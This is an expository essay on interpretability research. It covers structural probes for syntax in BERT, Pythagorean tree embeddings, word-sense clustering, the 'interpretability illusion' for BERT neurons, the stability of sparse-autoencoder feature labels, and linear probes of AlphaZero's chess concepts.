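John Hewitt, who devised the probe with Christopher Manning, explains it in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. A dependency tree shows this by linking each word to the word it depends on. "Chef" has a direct link to "was", while the path from "store" to "was" crosses four links. The number of links on the path between two words is their tree distance. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to redraw the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

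Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations encode these distances. An ordinary probe takes one activation and returns a label. Theirs takes the activations of two words in the same sentence, applies a matrix $B$ to the difference between them, and squares the length of the result:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

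Training fits a single $B$ for all sentences, adjusting it until these numbers come as close as possible to the tree distances in a collection of parsed newspaper sentences. To test $B$ on a new sentence, researchers compute the distance between every pair of words, join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and count the links that match the correct tree.

| Source of the distances | Correct links (%) | Correlation with tree distance |
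|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The first row requires no network, since about half the links in English sentences join adjacent words. The untrained layer is a better baseline, and training ELMo added 17 points to it. Hewitt and Manning did not include an untrained BERT, so their comparison separates the effects of training and architecture less cleanly for BERT than for ELMo. They also found that the tree information was compact, since scores stopped improving once $B$ mapped the activations to 64 or 128 dimensions.

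Hewitt acknowledges in his essay that the probe detects syntax only in a form it can extract. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) showed how much the results depend on the choice of probe and score. A simple parser of the same size as the structural probe recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, but the structural probe's distances correlated better with the true ones. Hewitt and Manning expected more flexible probes to parse better, so this does not refute them. They wanted to test the stricter claim that a single distance defined over the whole space gives every word's place in the tree relative to every other word.

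A more serious difficulty is that a probe can often use the meanings of words to work out how they fit together. If it has learned that chefs run out of food more often than stores do, it can link "chef" to "was" with less information about syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this with nonsense sentences with normal grammar. The probes scored lower on these, so earlier results probably reflected meaning as well as syntax.

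### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distance consistently worked better than plain distance, but they did not know why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) offered the explanation that plain distance cannot exactly match the distances between nodes in most trees, while squared distance always can. The paper came from a Google team that included Viégas, Wattenberg and Been Kim. (The conference proceedings list it under Reif, Yuan and colleagues.)

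A tree with a root $R$ and three children $A$, $B$ and $C$ cannot be laid out as points so that ordinary distance equals tree distance. Each child is one link from the root and two links from each of the other children. If the distances matched, $A$ and $B$ would be 2 apart and $R$ would be 1 from both, so $R$ would lie exactly halfway between them. By the same argument, $R$ would lie halfway between $A$ and $C$. $B$ and $C$ would then both be the point directly opposite $A$, when they should be 2 apart. Every tree with a branch contains this arrangement, so only unbranched chains can be placed this way.

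With squared distance, the four points fit on the corners of a cube:

$$R=(0,0,0),\quad A=(1,0,0),\quad B=(0,1,0),\quad C=(0,0,1).$$

Each child is at distance 1 from the root, and the squared distance between any two children is $1^2+1^2=2$, as the tree requires.

The same construction works for any tree. Give every link its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root $t_0$ at the origin and place each other node one step from its parent:

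$$f(t_0)=0,\qquad f(t_i)=f(\mathrm{parent}(t_i))+e_i.$$

The path between two nodes that are $m$ links apart consists of $m$ perpendicular steps of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared straight-line distance between the nodes is $m$, which is their tree distance. A tree with $n$ nodes needs $n-1$ dimensions. Coenen and colleagues call this arrangement a Pythagorean embedding.

All Pythagorean embeddings of a tree have the same distances between points, so they have the same shape and differ only in position, rotation and reflection. If researchers use a probe and find that the squared distances between points match the distances in a tree, they therefore know roughly what shape the points form.

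Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power lower than 2 works for every tree. For example, with a power of 1.5, a root's children must each lie 1 from the root and $2^{1/1.5}\approx1.59$ from each other. Four children fit, because the corners of a regular tetrahedron at distance 1 from its centre are 1.63 apart. Five do not, because the greatest spacing that all the pairs can share is 1.58. As the number of children grows, this maximum shrinks toward $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Squared distance requires a spacing of exactly $\sqrt2$, so any number of children fit. Higher powers also work for every tree, but the team knew of no simple description of the shapes they produce.

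The mathematics is sound, but it has two limits as an explanation of BERT. In a report published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a referee objected that the theorem concerns one tree at a time. The structural probe uses one matrix for all sentences, and the same words can form different trees in different sentences. The theorem also shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, not why training would produce it.

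### Random branches

A variation on the proof partly answers both objections. Instead of choosing perpendicular steps in advance, Coenen and colleagues draw each step at random, with $d$ coordinates that have mean zero and variance $1/d$. When $d$ is large, these steps have lengths close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so squared distance approximates tree distance. Each word can be placed using only its parent's position and a random vector of its own, without a plan for the whole tree. A note on PAIR's website describes how a network could build this arrangement gradually, by repeatedly moving each word closer to its parent's position plus its own vector, though nobody showed that BERT's layers do this.

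How good is the approximation? The paper gives the standard deviation of the squared distance as $\sqrt{m/2k}$ but never defines $k$ in the theorem or its proof. The correct value is easy to calculate. The difference between two words $m$ links apart is a sum of $m$ independent steps, so each of its coordinates is normal with variance $m/d$. Its squared length is $m/d$ times a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, whose variance is $2d$. This gives

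$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{m}{d}\sqrt{2d}=m\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

For words five links apart in BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.22, or 4% of the distance. If $k$ in the printed formula meant $d$, the result would be 0.05, which is much too small.

The error doesn't affect the argument at 1,024 dimensions, but Hewitt and Manning found that 64 to 128 were enough for BERT's trees. For words five links apart, the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 0.88 with 64 dimensions and 0.63 with 128. Purely random branches would blur a tree considerably in so few dimensions. If BERT's syntax does occupy so few, its branches are probably more orderly than random ones.

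### Pictures of the trees

To compare BERT with the ideal, Coenen and colleagues took context embeddings from layer 16 of BERT-large, applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix, and drew the result in two dimensions with PCA. They found pictures made with t-SNE and UMAP harder to interpret. Lines connected words that had a dependency link, and the colour of each line showed how far the distance between the two words departed from the expected value. For the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they placed BERT's tree beside an exact Pythagorean embedding, several random-branch embeddings, and points scattered at random. BERT's tree resembled the Pythagorean and random-branch embeddings but not the scattered points.

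They also drew dotted lines between words that were much closer than the tree predicted. Many of these pairs included a preposition, such as "part" and "of" or "sale" and "of". Since a few pictures cannot establish a pattern, the team then averaged the squared length of each type of link over many sentences. In a Pythagorean embedding, every link has length 1. In BERT, the averages ranged from about 1.2 for links such as verb to particle ("give" and "up") to 2.5 for links such as passive verb to auxiliary ("eaten" and "was").

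The paper suggests that BERT's syntax may have a quantitative side that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. This is mathematically possible because a link of weight $w$ can have a step of length $\sqrt{w}$, so that the squared distance between two words equals the sum of the weights along the path between them. The PAIR note suggests that the differences may instead reflect something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence. The team did not distinguish between these explanations.

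### Probing attention

Coenen and colleagues looked for syntax in BERT's attention as well as in its context embeddings. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with different weights. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so each ordered pair of words has 144 numbers measuring how much the first word attends to the second. The team combined these numbers into one vector per pair and trained linear probes on the vectors, using sentences from the same newspaper collection.

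One probe predicted whether two words had a dependency link, and was right 85.8% of the time on data in which half the pairs had one. The other predicted which of 30 types a known link belonged to, and was right 71.9% of the time. The team concluded that attention encodes syntactic information in a fairly simple form.

A referee asked whether 85.8% accuracy was good, since the paper compared it only implicitly, with a coin toss. Hewitt and Manning's figures allow a rough comparison with a rule that links every pair of adjacent words and no others. The rule would correctly classify about 49% of linked pairs and, in a 25-word sentence, about 96% of unlinked pairs, because few of those are adjacent. Its accuracy would be about 72% on balanced data drawn at random from such sentences. The probe does better than that, but much of its lead over a coin toss could come from attention to neighbouring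 words.

Always choosing the most common type would be right about 12% of the time, so the second probe's 71.9% is a stronger result. Its accuracy varied widely by type. It identified 97% of the links between a preposition and its object and 95% of those between a noun and its determiner, such as "the", but only 8% of those between a verb and an auxiliary, such as "has" in "has gone". Rarity does not explain the low figure for auxiliaries, because the test data held 6,914 of those links. It held only 5,146 links between the parts of a conjunction, and the probe identified 85% of them.

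### From clusters to a classifier

To study word meaning in the second half of the paper, the team built an interactive tool, later released as Context Atlas. It retrieves 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, runs them through BERT-base, and plots the word's context embeddings with UMAP. For "die", the plot showed three well-separated clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences also seemed to be ordered by how many people died. *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, an online companion by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, gives other examples. The noun and the verb "walk" formed separate clusters, while "class" split into social classes, school classes, class-action lawsuits and a mathematical term.

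At the first layer, the points for "happy" formed a spiral, ordered by the word's position in the sentence rather than by its meaning. A viewer who did not check the sentences could easily have mistaken the spiral for a semantic pattern. Patterns can also depend on which sentences are chosen. In 2021, several of the same researchers showed that a pattern found in one data set can disappear in another.

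UMAP, like t-SNE, can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the team tested the original embeddings with a classifier. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. For each sense of a word, they averaged the context embeddings to get a centroid. They then assigned each new occurrence of the word to the sense with the nearest centroid. If the word had not appeared in training, they used its most common sense.

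The classifier achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for the same method using ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense. The team reported that 71.1 beat the best published result at the time, though it has since been surpassed. BERT's embeddings improved on the most-common-sense baseline by 6.3 points, which is a real gain but smaller than the crisp clusters suggest.

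In the plots, word senses were often most separate in the middle layers and began to merge toward the end, but the classifier's accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer. How separate clusters look in two dimensions is evidently a poor guide to how well a method can tell senses apart in the original 768 dimensions.

Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, examined this gap between separable senses and separate clusters. They reduced the final-layer embeddings with PCA and trained a linear classifier to tell apart the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is". The classifier was right 80% of the time with 20 dimensions and 89% with 100, so senses do occupy different regions. Then they ran five clustering algorithms without sense labels. With default settings, none of them found distinct clusters. After 300 rounds of tuning, the best one scored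 0.457 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the dictionary's senses, below the 0.7 they regarded as the minimum for a significant match.

For "arms", the best algorithm put weapons in one group but divided bodily arms among several, partly by mood. Handcuffed arms, for example, were in a different group from arms that swept someone up for a kiss. Yenicelik and colleagues concluded that the regions for different senses merge into each other and also reflect sentiment and syntax. This conclusion fits the scale inside the "die" cluster better than it fits the gaps between clusters. They also suggested that the problem might lie in the dictionary, which separates senses sharply where BERT may represent meaning more flexibly. The two studies agree that BERT's embeddings carry information about sense, but the 2020 study gives good reason to doubt that clusters separated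 in a UMAP plot are also separated in the original space.

### The search for a sense subspace

Coenen and colleagues proposed that the space can represent both syntax and meaning because each occupies its own subspace, a set of directions within the larger space. To find a subspace for meaning, they trained a matrix much as Hewitt and Manning had done, but rewarded it for bringing together occurrences of a word that share a sense and moving apart those that don't. They limited the reward because training otherwise just pushed apart clusters that were already well separated. For comparison, they used random matrices of the same size.

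| Dimensions kept | Trained matrix (%) | Random matrix (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

With 128 dimensions, the trained matrix did as well as the full embeddings, and the team took this as support for a low-dimensional sense subspace. The results from random matrices make that conclusion much weaker. A random matrix contains no information about word senses, yet at 128 dimensions it scored only about a point and a half lower. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, and the classifier uses only those distances, so it can stay accurate after heavy compression even if sense information is spread through the whole space.

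The difference between the columns is better evidence. It grows as the number of dimensions shrinks, which suggests that some directions carry more information about word sense than others, but it does not show that the rest carry none. To test whether they do, the team could have removed the 128 trained dimensions and run the classifier on what remained.

The team compared the sense matrix $A$ with the syntax matrix $B$ by computing the singular values of $AB^T$. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along its main directions. Those of $AB^T$ fell toward zero faster than those of $A$ or $B$, which the team took as a sign that the two subspaces are perpendicular. But identical subspaces can give the same result. If $A$ and $B$ are the same diagonal matrix, with values 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the product has values 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, which also fall faster. If the subspaces were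 perpendicular, all the singular values of $AB^T$ would be zero.

One of the NeurIPS referees thought there was little evidence for separate subspaces, and that seems right. Coenen and colleagues call the idea a conjecture in their conclusion, and in the online companion they write that the subspaces are "perhaps" separate. The referees disagreed about the paper as a whole, and the area chair recommended acceptance because of one reviewer's enthusiasm, in a note that NeurIPS also published.

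### Joining two sentences

The last experiment tested what happens to a word's embedding when its context changes. Coenen and colleagues collected 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". They ran each sentence through BERT-base on its own, then ran the two sentences joined by "and". Each time, they compared the word's embedding with the centroids for its own sense and the other sense.

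On average the embeddings moved toward the wrong sense at every layer. At the last layer, the share of words that ended up closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Even the lower figure may understate the error rate, because each centroid was an average over all occurrences of the word in that sense, apparently including the one being tested. The comparison is still valid, since both conditions used the same centroids. Applying the trained sense matrix reduced the errors only slightly, to 2.27% and 7.31%.

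The team concluded that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". Their control counts against "indiscriminately", because joining a random sentence did not produce the shift. The effect seems to require a second sentence related to the other sense. It might depend on the repeated word itself, to which attention could give a large weight, or on the words around it. Testing a second sentence on the same topic as the other sense, but without the repeated word, would help distinguish these explanations.

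This experiment was the closest the study came to an intervention. The team changed the input and saw the embedding move as they had predicted, which is stronger evidence than a picture or a probe score. But they did not edit any activations or check what BERT predicted after the embedding moved. The study therefore did not test whether BERT uses the information about word sense, or the trees, in the form it found.

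### Later work on embedding geometry

The structural probe is still in use. Its squared distance shows whether two words are linked, but not the type of link or which word depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning had trained a second probe for each word's depth in the tree, which can supply the direction. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a probe that recovers type and direction along with distance, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested both methods on larger models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applied the 2019 method layer by layer to look for distinctions that an ordinary dependency tree does not mark.

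Researchers also began to study the transformed vectors themselves, not just the distances between them. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) did this in a version of BERT trained on many languages. Coenen and colleagues had found uneven results for different relations, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) studied this unevenness by replacing the single overall score with one for each of 42 relations.

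*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) examines where the geometry comes from, starting with a table of which words can follow which contexts. In its simplified model of training, words with similar rows in that table receive similar vectors. In a small example, animals and plants fell on opposite sides of the space, although the training data didn't label them as animals or plants. If the same holds for large models, researchers should expect clusters of related meanings wherever related words appear in similar contexts, and such clusters are weak evidence of what else a model has learned. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) moved from visual inspection to measurement, as the BERT study had, first examining clusters of word vectors by hand and then comparing them with psycholinguistic measures.

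Viégas and Wattenberg returned to the subject at Harvard. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, compares token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before context affects them. The team chose 20,000 tokens and computed how similar each was to every other in one model, then in a second model of the same family. If the two sets of similarities correlate, the models arrange their vocabularies alike, even if one uses more dimensions. Most pairs of models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families correlated strongly. Models in the Gemma 2 family did not, and the team could not explain why. In the larger Llama models, which have separate vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, only the vectors for predicting matched.

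The team also took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many PCA directions it took to explain 95% of their variation. In one GPT-2 model, the token "56" needed 508 directions, and its closest neighbours were other numbers. "Nissan" needed 599 and had other car makers nearby. Random vectors needed 605 on average. The fragment "oit" needed 635, and its neighbours had no obvious connection. Lee and colleagues judged how coherent these groups were by reading samples, so the link between low dimension and shared meaning is an observation that still needs a proper test.

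Unlike the BERT study, this one went on to edit activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. Lee and colleagues took the vectors that two models use to predict tokens, fitted a matrix $A$ that maps one set to the other, and used it to move a steering vector $v$ between the models:

$$h_T' = h_T + \alpha A v.$$

Here $h_T$ is an activation in the second model, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. One vector concerned short-sighted choices, such as taking a million dollars today over a billion in a year. In most cases the transferred vector changed the model's answers much as a vector made for that model did. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text from GPT-2 models about as well as the models' own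 vectors did.

They suggest that a push toward certain token vectors can carry through to the output because each layer adds to an activation instead of replacing it. If two models arrange those vectors alike, a push that works in one should work in the other. It is unclear how general this is, because the team transferred vectors only within a family, where models share a vocabulary and, they assume, much of their training data.

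## 2021: Misleading neurons and a study of a chess-playing network

Adam Pearce of Google worked on two studies in 2021 that looked for concepts inside networks in opposite ways. In the first, he and most of the researchers from the 2019 BERT study tried to infer what a neuron represented from the sentences that activated it most. In the second, he and Been Kim joined researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, to test whether a chess-playing network represented concepts that people had already defined.

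### Neuron 221

A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in a BERT-base activation. A common way to interpret a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, pick out those that give it the highest values, and look for what they share. This had worked well for image networks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, tried it on sentences.

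BERT adds a marker to the start of every sentence, and the team used the marker's activation in the last layer to represent the whole sentence. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and, within each source, ranked the sentences by how strongly they activated a given neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps questions phrased that way.

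The team then gave the same model passages from Wikipedia. The top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have had a convincing interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

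### Testing the patterns with annotators

To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten for a neuron, ten picked at random, or the top ten for a random direction $v$ in the 768-dimensional space. To find the top ten for a direction, the team ranked the sentence vectors $x$ by the dot product $x\cdot v$. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which source the sentences came from but not how the team had chosen them.

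| How the team chose the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern (%) | Neither did (%) | They disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| At random | 29 | 14 | 48 | 38 |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, so the comparison was necessary. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they found patterns, ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. Even so, the top-activating sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. The patterns were real properties of the sentences but poor evidence of what the neuron represented.

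On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. This average probably rests on very few neurons, because the published counts list only five to eight for each source. The result for random directions is firmer and more damaging, because their top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's, though nobody has reason to think that a random direction is a unit of BERT's computation. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron, or any other direction, stands for a concept. The concept vectors used in TCAV are directions too, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any such interpretation on several data sets.

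### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Part of the explanation is that the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's space. Their sentences formed separate clusters in a UMAP plot, and a linear classifier using the original vectors could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. Suppose sentence vectors had only two numbers, with Quora questions near $(0,5)$ and sentences from novels near $(0,-5)$. If the neuron is the first number, the top question might be $(2,5)$ and the top sentence from a novel $(2,-5)$. They activate the neuron equally but are 10 apart, so there is no reason to expect them to be about the same thing.

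This explains why the patterns differ between sources, but not why each source has a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to local coherence, meaning that sentences close together in BERT's space tend to be alike. If the top ten sentences come from one neighbourhood, they will share a topic regardless of the direction used to find them. The team calls such a shared topic a local concept. A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction from anywhere in the space. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one data set occupies.

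To test for local coherence, they compared how similar the top ten sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the rest. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not within either of the two Wikipedia sources, and both overlaps were tiny. Local coherence probably contributes to the illusion, but these results do not support the paper's claim that the patterns arise "primarily" from it.

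The team also found some evidence of global concepts. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a token rose or fell steadily from group to group. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen with probability

$$\frac{2}{5!}=\frac{1}{60}\approx 1.7\%.$$

Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four sources, so most trends did not hold across sources. That is still far above chance, since four independent sources would all show a trend in only about one in 13 million cases. But the tokens with the most trends across all four sources were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", much less specific than the topics annotators had named.

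A few unusual sentences also dominated the rankings. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team removed these sentences, and even when they removed the farthest 10%.

The study mainly covered the last layer of one model, and the team did not change a neuron's value to see how BERT's output changed. Neuron 221 may have a consistent function that its top sentences don't reveal.

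### The same problem in newer features

Many researchers now study features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a large set of directions $d_k$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b+\sum_k a_k(h)\,d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k(h)=0.$$

Each direction is a feature, and $a_k(h)$ is the strength of its activation. Researchers hope that features have single meanings more often than neurons do, but they still have to find out what each one means. *DECODE* (2026) gives the usual number of features as 16,384 to 262,144, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model some text that activates a feature and ask it to write a label. A second model scores the label by using it to predict where the feature will activate in other text.

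van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether these scores are stable. They took features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored each feature on four collections of text: two general ones, Wikipedia, and computer code. In other runs they kept the collection fixed and changed the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

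$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

which compares the variation between features with the variation in one feature's score from run to run. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for the most stable of their four scoring methods:

| What changed between runs | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
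|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random sample of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The average scores did not show how unstable individual features were. Pythia's mean score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections, while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

Differences between kinds of text explain only part of the inconsistency in the scores. A feature for program code may reasonably score worse on Wikipedia, but rankings also disagreed between the two general collections, and scores changed with a new sample from the same collection.

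The study did not directly test whether a feature's meaning changes in the way neuron 221's seemed to. The labels scored as similar across conditions on automatic measures, which is some evidence that features' meanings don't change this way. But two short labels may score as similar because they are phrased alike.

Individual cases more closely resemble the problem with BERT. One feature on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, was labelled "third-person singular verbs". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that text written to fit this label did not activate the feature, whose actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) applied this kind of check more systematically and found eight features that never activated on new text written to match their labels, even though the labels had scored above 0.9 for interpretability. For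 three of them, the cause may have been the way the new passages began.

The available examples can also leave out the text that matters most. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested words in short, fixed contexts and found that the programming keyword "endforeach" activated one feature more strongly than any other word did, although the keyword appeared in none of the catalogue's examples. *FADE* (2025) describes a feature for line breaks whose label was poor because the researchers' preprocessing had removed line breaks from the text. So newer features can mislead in much the same way as neurons, and writing new text to test a label is a better check than collecting more examples that fit it.

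The term "interpretability illusion" has since gained a second meaning. Makelov and colleagues used it in 2023 for a possible failure of methods that alter a chosen subspace of a network's activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition.

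### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

Researchers who define a concept first don't have to guess what a set of examples has in common. This is easier in chess than in ordinary language, because programmers have already written code that calculates many chess concepts for any position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used such code to study DeepMind's AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength by learning only from games against itself, so any human concepts in its network could not have come from copying human play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, co-wrote the paper.

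AlphaZero's network, which is not a transformer, receives the position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, such as one marking the squares of the player's knights and another marking those of the opponent's rooks. It passes these through twenty blocks of computation, each producing 16,384 numbers, and then outputs a probability for each move and the expected result of the game. AlphaZero combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but the team studied only the network.

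They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one returns 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They added 116 of their own.

They took positions from human games and trained a separate linear probe for every concept, at every block and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. If $z_n$ is the activation for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the concept, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimize

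$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right).$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero and makes it harder for the probe to fit noise in the training data. The method is related to TCAV, but the team did not calculate how moving along each probe's direction would change the network's output.

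### Reading a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues tested each probe on 30,000 new positions. For concepts with a range of values, they scored it by

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2},$$

where $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they doubled the accuracy and subtracted 1, so that guessing again scores 0.

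A what-when-where plot shows these scores for one concept, the "what". One axis gives the training step ("when") and the other gives the block ("where"). The scores at a fixed block show when in training a linear probe could first detect the concept. The scores across blocks at a fixed step show whether the network builds the concept up gradually or stops encoding it linearly. The scores at the start of training are a baseline, because the network's weights are still random.

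The probe's scores for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position were very low early in training and began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks, and it levelled off at around 128,000 of the million steps. At an $r^2$ of 0.75, the probe's typical error was half the standard deviation of the evaluations, so it closely matched a formula that AlphaZero had never been shown.

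In another plot, the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead even without the search. But a score can also rise with depth for a simpler reason: each step of computation combines only neighbouring squares, so the first blocks cannot detect a bishop's attack from across the board.

In the trained network, the scores for the difference in piece counts and for threats in general peaked at an early block and then fell sharply. The network may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe does not detect. McGrath and colleagues warn that researchers who plot only the last layer, for instance with t-SNE, may overlook such information.

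### How strong is the evidence?

The team compared their results with those of probes trained on the network's input, which showed what the network's computation had added. They also trained probes to predict a random number for each position. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task, which a probe could solve by memorizing. No probe can predict a random number for a position it has not seen, so its failure is little evidence of how much of a real concept the probe computed itself.

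The probes' errors gave better evidence that the probes had found something in the network. The team examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will play out the exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to take the capture into account. The errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the programs.

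McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts in a regression to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Before seeing the quantitative results, Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages of training. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment of AlphaZero's play fits the order in the regression.

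These results don't prove that the network uses the concepts the probes detect. The team acknowledges that a probe may detect something that only accompanies a concept, and that it is difficult to change one concept in a chess position without changing others. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. The team considered changing the network's activations instead, but thought this might produce states that don't normally occur. By the standard of the BERT study, the probes should also be tested on positions from another source, such as AlphaZero's games against itself.

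Probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to define. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts in AlphaZero, without labels chosen in advance. The researchers kept the concepts they could teach to another AI system, then had four leading grandmasters study positions that illustrated them.

### A board in the input

AlphaZero's input already contains the board. McGrath and colleagues could read the number of each player's pieces from the input and from every block, at every stage of training. If being able to recover the board is enough for a world model, AlphaZero has one before it computes anything. The informative findings are about concepts the network has to work out from the board, such as a threat of checkmate.

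*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) contrasts AlphaZero, which has the structure of the board and the rules of the game built in, with Othello-GPT, which starts with neither. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, each an arbitrary token that doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours. To represent the colour of one disc, it may have to keep track of many earlier captures. Finding the contents of a square in Othello-GPT would therefore be a substantial discovery, though it is trivial in AlphaZero. Li and colleagues also adapted the what-when-where plot, replacing AlphaZero's training time with the size of the probe.

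## 2022: A board found inside a transformer trained on Othello moves

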